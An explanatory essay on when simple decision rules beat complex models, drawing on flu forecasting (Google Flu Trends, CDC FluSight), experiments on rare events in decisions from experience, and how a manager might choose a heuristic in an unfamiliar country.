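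Katsikopoulos and colleagues say the rule has zero variance because it has no adjustable parameters. Old data does add no variance, but each forecast still contains the noise in the latest figure, which is why other methods beat the rule when the underlying level is stable. They cite a 1998 comparison by William Sherden that is consistent with this. Economists predicted stable quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, and volatile ones such as interest rates worse.

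Flu returns most winters, but its timing and size vary. In 2026 the American season began unusually early, and researchers have linked this to a mutation in the H1N1 virus that may help it evade existing immunity. According to *How flu admissions compare to past seasons*, in Becker's Hospital Review, there had been 2.1 hospital admissions per 100,000 people by the 41st week of the year, the highest rate for that point since at least 2010, so a forecast based on a typical October would have been too low.

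### Always a week late

The rule adapts quickly after a change but cannot predict one. Every forecast is too low by a week's growth while flu is rising and too high while it is falling. Castle warns that the rule cannot work while an epidemic grows exponentially.

A natural repair is to assume that the latest change will continue. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this the trend-recency heuristic:

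p(t) = o(t − 1) + a × (o(t − 1) − o(t − 2))

with a = 1. Setting a = 0 gives back the original rule, and values in between damp the trend. From CDC data for 2004 to 2007, they estimated the best value as 0.44. The next table applies all three versions to an invented outbreak in which the share of flu visits runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 4, 2%.

| Actual share | Latest value (a = 0) | Damped trend (a = 0.44) | Full trend (a = 1) |
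|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Average error | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.25 |

The person who follows the full trend does best while the share is rising and worst just after the peak, when she predicts 12% but the share has fallen to 4%. On the real figures for 2007 to 2015, adding a trend, damped or not, reduced the average error only slightly. When the researchers measured error as a percentage of the true share, the original rule had a smaller error than the full trend and came within one percentage point of the damped trend.

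The weakness matters more for longer-range forecasts. If flu admissions grow by 20% a week, a forecast that repeats the latest figure is a sixth too low after one week. After four weeks, the true number is more than double the forecast.

### Search data with the official figures

The errors in Google Flu Trends followed patterns that Google's engineers could have used to correct them. If the estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, and the errors also varied with the season. From 2009 to 2013, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 points, compared with 0.31 for a regression on past official figures with seasonal terms. A model that combined the two and corrected for Google's recent errors had an average error of 0.23, so the search data did contain information that the official figures lacked.

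*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar gain. It compared a model that used only past flu levels with one that also used Google's estimates, both refitted constantly as new figures came in. Adding the Google data cut the error on new weeks by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data went into the fitting. The baseline was a fitted model rather than the latest-value rule, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues had found those two almost equally accurate on the final figures.

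Kandula and Shaman trained a random forest on the official and Google figures from the previous three weeks to correct Google's estimates. Over five seasons this reduced the mean squared error by 44%, and by 80% in 2012–13, the season of Google's most embarrassing failure. The corrected estimates were closer to the final official figure than the CDC's own first figure for the same week. The latest-value rule uses the CDC's first figure for the previous week, so it would presumably have done worse.

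### The latest figure as a yardstick

Since 2013 the CDC has run a yearly flu forecasting exercise called FluSight. Research groups and companies submit forecasts every week. In recent years they have forecast the number of people admitted to hospital with flu in the current week and each of the next three. The CDC combines the forecasts into an ensemble by taking their median. It also computes a baseline, which carries the latest figure forward and adds a range of uncertainty based on the size of past weekly changes.

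The main measure is the weighted interval score, which penalises wide forecast ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, give US national scores for the three seasons up to spring 2025. Average errors are in hospital admissions.

| Season | Score, latest-value baseline | Score, ensemble | Average error, baseline | Average error, ensemble |
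|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 3,716 | 2,590 | 4,649 | 3,931 |
| 2023–24 | 2,454 | 1,804 | 3,369 | 2,890 |
| 2024–25 | 5,025 | 2,828 | 6,698 | 4,103 |

The ensemble beat the baseline every season, including on forecasts for individual states. Part of its lead comes from better ranges. In 2023–24, the outcome fell inside the baseline's 50% range only 10.5% of the time. The ensemble's errors were also smaller than the baseline's, by about 15% in the first two seasons and 39% in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes. Katsikopoulos and colleagues expect the latest-value rule to do well when change is rapid, but these forecasts reached up to three weeks ahead, so the baseline's figure had time to go out of date.

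Individual models did much worse against the baseline than the ensemble did. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. In 2023–24, the baseline still beat 9 of the 28 models that the CDC scored. The ensemble also did poorly at turning points. According to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, its 50% range missed both the rise in November 2023 and the fall in January 2024.

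The models in the ensemble may be elaborate, but the CDC gives each one the same weight, as an investor does with 1/N. Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to models that had recently done well. In 2022–23, a weighted average based on the previous four weeks scored 9,145 on the national forecasts, far worse than the baseline. In 2024–25, the same method scored 2,310 and beat the equal-weight ensemble. The best version changed from season to season, so they suggest the CDC may do best to keep the plain median for now.

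### Complexity or neglect

Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that Google's engineers responded to failure by making the model more complex when a simpler one would have adapted faster. After the second failure, the engineers had asked whether their model was too simple. Castle replies that the important thing is for a model to adapt when the level of a series shifts, which simplicity doesn't guarantee. The long-run average in the invented series was slow to recover, even though it is about as simple as a forecast can be. A complex model can recover quickly if someone corrects it every week with the latest official figure.

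Castle also argues that a strict enough test for each variable can avoid overfitting. If a researcher tests 10,000 irrelevant variables, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of passing, she keeps one on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google cut 50 million search terms to 45 and its flu forecasts still failed. A stricter test would not have removed the basketball searches, because their link with winter is real. That link stops being useful only when flu arrives in summer.

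The history of one FluSight entry supports Castle. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which uses the kind of AI model that generates images. In 2023–24 it scored 10% worse than the baseline and ranked 20th of 27 models on that measure. After more development, it scored 29% better than the baseline in 2024–25 and had the lowest average error of 36 models. Persistence seems to help teams in general. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that teams with more years in the exercise tended to forecast more accurately, though the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. It also found that no type of model was consistently best.

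Google, by contrast, left its model essentially unchanged from 2009 to 2013, although the CDC's weekly figures showed how far off it was. The latest-value rule was therefore more accurate than a complex model that nobody was correcting. Running the rule beside a complex model takes almost no effort, and if Google had published the comparison, its users could have seen by 2012 that last week's official figure was the better guide.

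## Choosing after a handful of tries when the important event is rare

Some decisions depend on an event so rare that even an experienced person may never have seen it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a parent and a doctor discussing the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. About one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine. The parent reads this figure on a government website and worries. The doctor knows the figure too, but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen one of them have a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87% chance of having seen none.

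Hertwig and colleagues say that the parent decides from description and the doctor largely from experience. They ran an experiment to test whether description and experience lead to different choices.

### Reading the odds or drawing from the gamble

In one experiment, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it. Clicking was free, and they could continue until they felt confident enough to choose which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each student answered three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each one.

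| Option with the higher average | Other option | Rare event | Chose the higher average, readers | Chose the higher average, drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4, chance 0.8 | Win 3 for sure | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Win 4, chance 0.2 | Win 3, chance 0.25 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32, chance 0.1 | losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 4, chance 0.8 | losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
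| Win 32, chance 0.1 | Win 3 for sure | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32, chance 0.025 | Win 3, chance 0.25 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The readers chose as if the rare event counted for more than its probability, while the drawers chose as if it counted for less. Kahneman and Tversky had built the readers' pattern into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. In the third problem, 64% of the readers accepted a sure loss of 3 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 32, but only 28% of the drawers did.

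Neither group was good at finding the better option. Averaged over the six problems, the readers chose it 51% of the time and the drawers 41%. The choice had little effect on expected earnings, though, because the average payoffs in each pair differed by at most 0.2 points, or 0.4 cents.

The drawers stopped early, after a median of 15 draws, or about seven per button. As a result, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability predicted. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 never saw the win of 32. In the third, all 12 people who had seen the big loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it more often. Many of the drawers were therefore responding sensibly to what they had seen.

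### How much of the gap is luck

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled 80 sets of raw data in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after drawing outcomes. They compared these with about 31,000 choices by people who had read the odds. The two groups' choices differed in the same direction as in Haifa, but by an average of only 9.7 percentage points.

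That average covers two different kinds of problem. When one option was a sure thing, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared. Only 28% of the choices included a sure thing, and two studies supplied more than half of the rest, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular decision.

Part of the gap comes from sampling error, the difference between the frequencies a person sees and the true probabilities. In 36% of the cases where people chose when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

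Researchers can separate sampling error from other causes by telling one person what another person drew. In *Decisions from experience*, Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) did this with students at Michigan State University. The drawers' choices differed by 18 points from those of people who read the true odds, and by 11 points from those of people who read a summary of the drawers' own samples, so sampling error accounted for about 7 of the 18 points. When Tim Rakow and colleagues ran a similar test in 2008, only 4.8 points remained after they removed sampling error, so the share due to sampling error is uncertain.

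Other researchers had people draw 100 times or arranged the draws to match the true odds. Across 11 comparisons that reduced or removed sampling error, Wulff and colleagues found an average remaining gap of 14.8 points. This is larger than the overall average, probably because most of these experiments offered a sure option. More recent experiments with the gambles most common in this research also found that a gap remained. People who drew a sample themselves gave small probabilities less weight than people who read a description of the same sample.

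Researchers have not settled what causes the remainder. One suggestion is that people rely too much on their latest draws, which seldom include a rare event. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of the choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided for themselves when to stop, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Perhaps people stop once a few draws have made one option look better. The last draws would then agree with the choice even if people gave all draws equal weight.

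Another suggestion is that people give too little weight even to the rare events they do see. The evidence is mixed, with 12 analyses reporting too little weight and 14 reporting too much.

### Choosing the better average

Many of the drawers' choices fit a simple rule that Hertwig and Pleskac call the natural-mean heuristic. The person averages the outcomes she has drawn from each option and chooses the option with the higher average. She doesn't need to estimate any probabilities, and she ignores how many draws each average rests on. Robin Hau and colleagues compared 15 models in 2008, and this rule was among the few that best predicted people's choices.

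In the pooled data, people chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed one. People who read the odds chose the higher average only 55% of the time. The 89% figure overstates the support for the rule, because someone who has drawn only zeros from one button and only threes from the other will choose the threes under almost any rule.

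The third problem in the table shows how the rule goes wrong. Option A costs 3 for sure. Option B costs 32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it costs 3.2 on average and is slightly worse. The chance of seeing no loss in seven draws from B is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so 48% of people see B cost nothing and choose it. The other 52% have seen at least one loss. Even a single loss gives B an average cost of 32/7 ≈ 4.6, so they choose A.

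More draws don't steadily improve this choice. After ten draws, one loss makes B look worse than A (an average loss of 3.2 against 3), so only the 35% of people who have seen no loss choose B. After eleven draws, one loss gives an average of 2.9, so everyone who has seen one loss or none chooses B, which is 70% of people. Even after 100 draws, 45% choose wrongly, because the two options are so close that the rule is little better than a coin toss. A wrong choice loses an extra 0.2 points on average.

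Choosing after a handful of tries is more dangerous when the event is rarer and more serious. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires roughly 3/p draws.

| Probability of the event | Not seen in 7 draws | Not seen in 20 draws | Not seen in 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
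| 0.1 | 48% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 93% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

### The case for small samples

Each of the seven draws takes a few seconds, so participants could easily have drawn more. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that participants stopped partly because small samples make the options look more different than they are, which makes choosing easier.

After seven draws, nobody sees the true difference of 0.2 between A and B. People who have seen no loss see a difference of 3 in favour of B, 15 times the true size. People who have seen one loss see a difference of about 1.6 in favour of A, eight times the true size. Samples generally exaggerate the difference because some of them favour the wrong option. Averaging over many samples gives the true difference, because those that favour the wrong option cancel some of the others. But each person sees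 only her own sample, so this averaging doesn't correct the difference she sees.

Hertwig and Pleskac simulated choices between 1,000 random pairs of gambles to measure how much accuracy people lose by drawing small samples. Each gamble paid an amount between 0 and 100 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The true averages of the two gambles differed by 15.2 points on average, but after two draws from each, the sample averages differed by 23.1. Someone who chose the gamble with the higher sample average picked the better one 60% of the time after one draw from each, 78% after five and 81% after seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 added only two percentage points.

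Hertwig and Pleskac's experiment at Michigan State supports the claim that small samples make choosing easier. On a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult), the median rating was 3 for people who read the true odds, 2 for people who drew their own samples, and 1 for people who read a summary of someone else's sample. Among those who drew their own, people who had drawn 12 times or fewer found choosing easier than those who had drawn more. But the link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.09), and Hertwig and Pleskac don't claim that an easier choice is a better one.

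Yaakov Kareev had made a similar argument about correlations. He calculated that people are more likely to notice a real link between two things in samples of about seven, because such samples tend to exaggerate it. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected that small samples also show links that don't exist, as when someone learns a cue backwards from a few pairs of cities. Klaus Fiedler and Kareev replied that a smaller sample can still lead to better choices when a person only has to pick the better of two options and acts only on strong evidence.

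### Why the defence fails for rare disasters

The simulated gambles contained almost no rare disasters. Hertwig and Pleskac drew probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one gamble in 50 had an outcome with less than a 1% chance. A person could miss such an outcome and lose almost nothing. No payoff was above 100, so the outcome could change a gamble's average by at most one point, while the two gambles typically differed by 15.

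The sample-average rule can fail badly when a rare loss is large enough to make an option worse on average. Suppose option A still costs 3 for sure, but option B now costs 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. B costs 10 on average, more than three times as much as A. After seven draws from B, 93% of people have seen no loss, so they choose B under the sample-average rule. The rule is therefore right for only 7% of people, compared with 81% in the simulation. The choice also feels easy to the 93%, because their samples clearly favour B by 3.

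The few who do see the loss overreact. One loss in seven draws gives an average cost of 143, 14 times the true figure. The average estimate across everyone, including these few, is exactly 10, so the rule is unbiased, but its variance is very high.

Ignoring some of the data, the usual remedy for high variance, doesn't help here because the rare loss never appeared in the sample. A mild prior helps a little. If a person adds one imaginary loss of 1,000 and one imaginary draw without a loss to her seven real draws, B's average loss becomes 1,000/9 ≈ 111, and she chooses A. But she has to know already that a loss of 1,000 is possible. If she adds such a loss to every option that has never harmed her, she will also reject many safe ones.

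She could draw more often, but outside the laboratory draws usually have real consequences. Hertwig (2012), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, mentions the decision whether to back up a computer's hard drive. Each month without a backup is a draw that saves some effort and usually does no harm, but the first bad one destroys the files. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event with probability 0.01, a person would need 299 draws, and on average about three of them would be disasters.

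It is easier to use other people's draws. Forty-three people who have each tried B seven times have 301 draws between them, which is enough if they pool their results. The odds on a medicine leaflet are a pooled record like this, so the doctor has good reason to take the published seizure rate more seriously than her own memory. Parents have the same reason to trust published figures on the diseases that the vaccine prevents, since most of them have never seen those diseases.

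These experiments are simpler than most real decisions. Olschewski (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, notes that researchers mostly study repeated choices between two options with numerical feedback, probably because they wanted to compare the results with choices from description. In the laboratory, each button also keeps the same odds throughout, so a long enough sample will reveal them, but in real situations the odds can change.

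### The turkey illusion

Gigerenzer uses the story of a turkey to show what goes wrong when someone treats uncertainty as if it were risk. Mahajan (2023), in *Psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on risk literacy*, gives a version beside an interview with him. A turkey in a pen gets food on the first day and assumes that it will get food every day. If it sometimes goes hungry, it learns that there is a risk of going hungry. After 100 days comes Thanksgiving, and the farmer kills it. (Bertrand Russell had told the story earlier about a chicken.)

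Suppose the turkey estimates its chance of being fed tomorrow by adding one imaginary day with food and one without to its record. Its estimate is 2/3 (67%) after one day of feeding, 11/12 (92%) after ten days, and 101/102 (99%) after 100 days. Because the estimate rises with each feeding, it is highest on the evening before the turkey is killed.

The people who drew seven times from B needed more draws, but another hundred quiet days would only have made the turkey more confident. The turkey treats every day as a draw from the same gamble, when the farmer is feeding it because he intends to kill it. To see the danger, it would have to know why it gets food or what happened to last year's turkeys. It can't learn this from the other birds in the pen, because none of them has lived through a Thanksgiving.

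Gigerenzer mainly criticizes banking. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, write that the value-at-risk calculations of large banks "have missed every crisis and prevented none". Value at risk is an estimate, usually based on past prices, of the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. If the past prices come from a calm period, the estimate is low, and it can be lowest just before a crash.

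City AM's *Risk savvy*, a review of Gigerenzer's book, reports that investment banks called the 2007 credit crunch a "25-sigma event", meaning a change 25 standard deviations from the average. According to the review, such an event should occur once in 100,000 years, yet it happened several days in a row. The 100,000-year figure is far too low, because if daily price changes followed a bell curve, even a fall of six standard deviations would come only about once in four million years. Since the banks reported several such events in a row, we should conclude that their model was wrong.

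The story is a fair criticism of these models, but it applies equally to some simple rules. A turkey that used the sample-average rule, or predicted tomorrow from the latest day, would also expect breakfast on Thanksgiving. A calm decade can't mislead an investor who splits her money equally, but splitting it equally doesn't protect her when all her investments fall together.

In the interview with Mahajan, Gigerenzer advises people to trust their intuition only where they have a lot of experience. But the turkey had 100 days of experience, so a person also has to ask whether hers could have included the event she fears. If the odds are fixed, a record without losses roughly limits how likely a loss can be. After seven tries without a loss, the chance of one on each try could still be as high as 35%, since 0.65⁷ is about 5%, and after 100 tries it could still be 3%. If the odds can change,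 as they did for the turkey, the record doesn't provide even that limit.

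## Picking the right rule for an unfamiliar situation

A person in an unfamiliar situation has to choose a rule before she can choose an option. On the ecological view, she should use the rule that fits the environment. But to tell which rule fits, she has to know the environment, and she has little information about it.

Suppose a manager is hiring a salesperson in a country where her firm has never hired anyone. Two people apply, and she knows whether each one passed the firm's sales test, has a former employer's recommendation, and has a degree. Applicant X passed the test but has no recommendation or degree, while Applicant Y failed the test but has both. At home she goes by the test, which would mean hiring X. If she instead counts how many cues favor each applicant, she would hire Y.

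The table shows how often each rule would pick the better applicant in three imaginary countries, assuming the cues are independent and the two applicants differ on every cue.

| How often each cue is right | Follow the test | Count the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Test 90%, the other two 60% | 90% | 79% |
| Recommendation 90%, the other two 60% | 60% | 79% |
| All three 70% | 70% | 78% |

Counting gives nearly the same result everywhere, while following the test can be the best or the worst choice. If only the first two countries were possible, she should follow the test only if she were at least 64% sure she was in the first. The firm wrote the test for customers at home, so she may well be less sure than that.

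### Rules she cannot use

Gigerenzer's school has several answers to how people select a rule. One is that memory and knowledge make the choice easier by ruling out most of the toolbox. Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini (2024), in *Simon's scissors*, call the set of rules open to a person in a given situation a cognitive niche. The manager could use the recognition heuristic only if she had heard of one applicant's former employer and not the other's, and abroad she has probably heard of neither. She would need weights to use a weighted sum and a ranking of the cues to use take-the-best, but to count cues she only has to know whether each one is a point for or against an applicant.

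But a rule she can use may still be a bad one. She may even be wrong about which way a cue points, as the Berlin students were when Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked them about mammals, highways and fuel use. For example, a warm recommendation is a bad sign in a country where employers recommend people they want to get rid of.

Gigerenzer writes in *Why Heuristics Work* that people tend to check whether a rule suits the situation before they use it routinely. Hilbig and Richter object in *Homo heuristicus outnumbered* that until someone explains how this check works, the recognition heuristic is less simple and less precise than its defenders say.

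### Learning which rule pays

The best-developed answer is that people learn which rule to use from the results they get. In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) proposed a theory of strategy selection learning in which each rule starts with some credit, based on past experience with similar problems. The chance that a person uses a rule equals its share of the total credit. If the rule earns the person money, its credit grows by that amount.

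Four experiments tested the theory. In the first, participants made 168 choices between two companies, each described by five yes-or-no cues whose validities they knew, and learned after each choice whether they had been right. For some participants, take-the-best was right 92% of the time and a weighted sum of the cues 58%. For others it was the reverse. People gradually moved towards the rule that worked better in their environment. In all four experiments, the rule that performed best also became the best predictor of people's choices after enough feedback.

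Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, applied the theory to an experiment by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks. Their 24 participants made 180 choices between shares, paying 1 penny for each of up to six cues and earning 7 pence for each correct answer. Someone who bought all the cues could make at most 1 penny per choice, while someone who guessed made 3.5 pence on average. Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 initially leaned towards weighing all the evidence and had to learn not to, although weighing costs against benefits from the start would have led them to buy few cues.

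He also warns that researchers cannot observe a strategy directly. They infer it from what people look up and choose, and a theory without strategies might explain the same behaviour.

Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski (2013), in *The environment matters*, found the same initial tendency to use all the information. Participants chose between two oil-drilling sites 156 times, with six cues, free information and feedback after every choice. A weighted sum worked best in one environment and take-the-best in the other. In each, the better rule was right 88% of the time and the other rule 62%. Participants averaged 85% in the weighted-sum environment and 81% in the take-the-best environment, where they improved more because they had to unlearn the habit of using every cue. Pairs who decided together learned faster than individuals. Other experiments found a weaker tendency to use everything.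 Pachur (2022) reviewed studies in which people see all the facts at once, as in an applicant's file, and found very mixed results, with many people relying on only some of the facts.

The learning theory falls short when different cases need different rules. Suppose the test is the best guide for engineers and counting is the best guide for sales staff, and the manager hires equal numbers of each. Both rules succeed equally often overall, so someone who tracks only each rule's total success can't tell which to use. But in 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles, mixing different types of problem at random, and found that participants concentrated more on the most probable outcome when it was much more probable than the others, or when they had little time. Participants got no feedback, so they must have used features of the problem to decide how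 to approach it.

### Why the manager learns slowly

The participants in these experiments had advantages that the manager lacks. In the oil-drilling task, the two rules disagreed on half of the questions. The published accuracies imply that both rules were always right when they agreed, and that the better rule was right in 10 of every 13 disagreements. Participants therefore saw the rules disagree 78 times within an hour.

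In the first imaginary country, following the test and counting lead to different hires in only 18% of cases, and the test is right in 80% of those. In the third country, they lead to different hires in 21% of cases, and counting is right in 70% of those. If the manager waits for five disagreements and adopts the rule that was right in most of them, she picks the better rule 94% of the time in the first country and 84% of the time in the third. Seeing five disagreements takes about 28 hires in the first country and 24 in the third, or eight to nine years at three hires a year.

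Even this is optimistic, because it assumes she finds out which applicant was better. The feedback in the experiments showed this, but the manager sees only how the person she hired turns out. If she hires X and he does moderately well, she doesn't know whether Y would have sold more.

Experience from home can slow her down further. Suppose each successful hire adds one point to the rule that recommended it, and failures add nothing. If she arrives with 90 points for the test and 10 for counting, she will follow the test nine times out of ten. Counting needs 80 more successes than the test before she is equally likely to use either. Rieskamp used the theory to explain why participants in an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer adapted only slowly when the environment changed. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive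 toolbox and expertise*, propose that choosing the right mental tool is expertise that people acquire through practice. If so, the manager is a novice abroad but still has the confidence of the expert she is at home.

### Maps and rules for finding rules

Researchers can also work out in advance which rule suits which environment, as they did for redundant cues, unequal weights and small samples in the contests on many data sets. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a computer method that searches for the rules that best balance accuracy against effort in a given setting. The method rediscovered take-the-best and the weighted sum without starting from them, and the researchers tested its predictions on more than 2,300 people.

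Such a map is useful to someone who knows where her situation falls on it. One cue is enough when it is much better than the rest, and counting the cues that favor each option is safer when they are about equally good. The manager doesn't know how good her cues are, but she can see from the map that she needs to find out whether one is much better than the others.

Marewski and colleagues try to help at an earlier stage, with 13 "meta-heuristics", or rules for finding rules. One idea is that a heuristic contains clues about the environment in which it works, so a person can ask what would have to be true for it to succeed. For leaders, the rule "first listen, then speak" makes sense if junior colleagues keep quiet once the boss has given an opinion. Similarly, it makes sense for the manager to follow the test if people who do well on it also sell well to local customers. She can ask a local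 sales director whether that is plausible before she hires anyone.

They also quote rules that firms learned when entering foreign markets, which Christopher Bingham and Kathleen Eisenhardt collected in 2011. One of these, "Work with experienced local country manager", may be the most useful for our manager because it replaces the feedback she lacks with someone else's. The rule works only if the firm can recognise a good local manager, and choosing one is another hiring decision in the same unfamiliar country.

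Meta-heuristics produce candidate rules but don't determine which one to use. Marewski and colleagues say that a simple principle is not a heuristic if the insight behind it fails empirical tests. By that definition, the manager can't know in her first week whether "follow the test" is a heuristic or just a habit.

*Fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2025) presents heuristics to managers as "analytical models of intuition". Someone writes out the rule behind a gut feeling so that others can examine when it does well and when it doesn't. The paper also tries to clear up common misconceptions. Gigerenzer's earlier list of these includes the belief that clever people weigh everything while less able people take shortcuts. He replies that, in experiments, mental ability seems to have more to do with selecting the right heuristic than with carrying it out. This is plausible,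 since carrying one out can be as simple as counting to three, and it means that the theory is least specific about the hardest part, which is choosing the heuristic.

### The regress

If the manager should think about which rule to use, perhaps she should also think about how to choose the rule, and then about how to choose a way of choosing. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes how the same reason seems to justify each step. Deciding takes effort, so a complete description of her problem should include the different ways of deciding. But choosing among those also takes effort, so the description should include the different ways of making that choice too, and so on without end.

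Thorstad argues that a solution should say which of these problems a person actually faces, show that there is usually something rational to do in it, and make it believable that real people face such a problem. Some theorists keep adding levels and prove that the series settles on an answer. That may meet the second demand, but it doesn't meet the third, because a manager choosing between two applicants is not solving an infinite series of problems.

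Thorstad's solution is to assess each level separately. Whom to hire, which rule to use and how long to spend choosing the rule are different questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. This departs from Herbert Simon's view, which many researchers share, that behaviour is rational if it results from an appropriate way of deciding. Simon would conclude that if counting was a sensible method, hiring Y was rational too, while Thorstad holds that the manager may have been right to count and still have hired someone she had more reason to reject.

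Rieskamp sees a similar regress in the idea that people select rules by comparing costs and benefits, because they would need a rule for the comparison and a way to select that rule. Learning from feedback avoids this because past success makes some rules more likely to be used, without a separate decision about how to select them. This is a good account of what people do when results come in often. Without results, the process still stops, but at whatever rule the person used before. Thorstad's answer doesn't depend on feedback and removes the paradox for the manager, but it doesn't help her decide between the test and the count.

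### Can anyone find a good toolbox?

Gigerenzer argues that people need heuristics partly because many problems are intractable, such as finding the shortest round trip for a travelling salesman. In 2018, Maria Otworowska and colleagues turned this argument against his programme by asking how a person, or evolution, could come to have a toolbox of heuristics that fits the environment. Patricia Rich and colleagues extended their work in 2021.

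In one formal model, an environment is a list of situations, each described by a set of facts, together with the actions that would be good enough in each. A toolbox is a limited number of simple rules plus a way of selecting among them. Finding a toolbox that leads to good enough actions in a required share of the situations has been proved NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method can solve every instance of this problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

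The huge number of possible toolboxes would not by itself make the task hard. Twenty books can be ordered in 2.4 billion billion ways, but a child can alphabetize them in a few minutes. The proof shows that no comparable shortcut works for building a toolbox in every environment. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon had proved something similar for a single rule in 2006 by showing that finding the most accurate cue order for take-the-best is NP-hard.

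In Rich and colleagues' model, guaranteeing even a minimal degree of success is intractable, so the problem remains even if people need only a good toolbox rather than the best one. It stayed intractable when they added several plausible assumptions that might have made it easier.

A better reply is that the proof concerns guarantees across all possible environments. Ranking cues by validity takes little computation and usually gives an accurate rule on the data sets researchers have collected, so real environments may be much easier than the worst case. Gigerenzer's school would then have to show what makes them easier and how people or evolution exploited it. Plentiful feedback doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the model already includes the full list of situations and good actions, and the hard part is searching for rules that cover the list.

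The manager has the opposite problem. With three cues, take-the-best has 3! × 2³ = 48 possible versions, counting the orders and directions of the cues. She could check all of them in an afternoon, but she has no past cases to check them on.

### Who chose the cues?

In the experiments and simulations, researchers had already chosen the facts to include, which is the main objection in Felin and Koenderink's *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (2022). In the city-size task, for example, researchers supplied nine cues, all at least slightly relevant to population. Felin and Koenderink argue that in everyday life there are an indefinite number of things a person might notice, and the important one may be small or hidden.

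One proposal is that people notice things by looking for something. Someone who has lost her keys scans the room with a picture of the keys in mind and ignores much larger objects. On this view, a fact likewise becomes a cue only when a person has a question it might answer.

Their account of the programme is sometimes inaccurate. They describe the recognition heuristic as drawing on extra facts, such as knowing that Munich hosts the Oktoberfest, but the rule uses only whether a person has heard of the name. They say they want to limit the programme to tasks where someone has supplied the relevant cues, not reject it. The objection is strong within that limit, and the manager example shows how much can depend on it.

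Suppose each of her three cues is right only 60% of the time. Following the test alone gets 60% of hires right, and counting the cues gets 65%. Suppose also that a fourth cue, whether the applicant has sold to family-owned businesses before, would be right 90% of the time in this country, but the application form doesn't ask about it. Choosing the better rule for the cues on the form gains her five percentage points, and asking the missing question would gain her at least another 25.

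Feedback about the two rules would show the manager only that both often fail, not which cue is missing. That might prompt her to look for something else, but neither take-the-best nor counting has a step for that. Felin and Koenderink's alternative doesn't fully solve the problem either, because if people find cues by looking for something, she still has to know what to look for. A local colleague could tell her, so in practice the best answer is again to learn from others.

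### Does "it works where it fits" say anything?

Critics also suspect that ecological rationality can't be proved wrong, because any success or failure of a heuristic can be explained afterwards by whether it fitted the environment. Marewski and colleagues' definition comes close to having this problem, since it excludes principles whose underlying insight fails a test.

The claim is testable if researchers describe the fit before they see the results. They have often done so, and the results have sometimes contradicted their predictions. For example, noncompensatory weights should have favoured take-the-best, but the rule performed worse than its greedy version in an environment with such weights.

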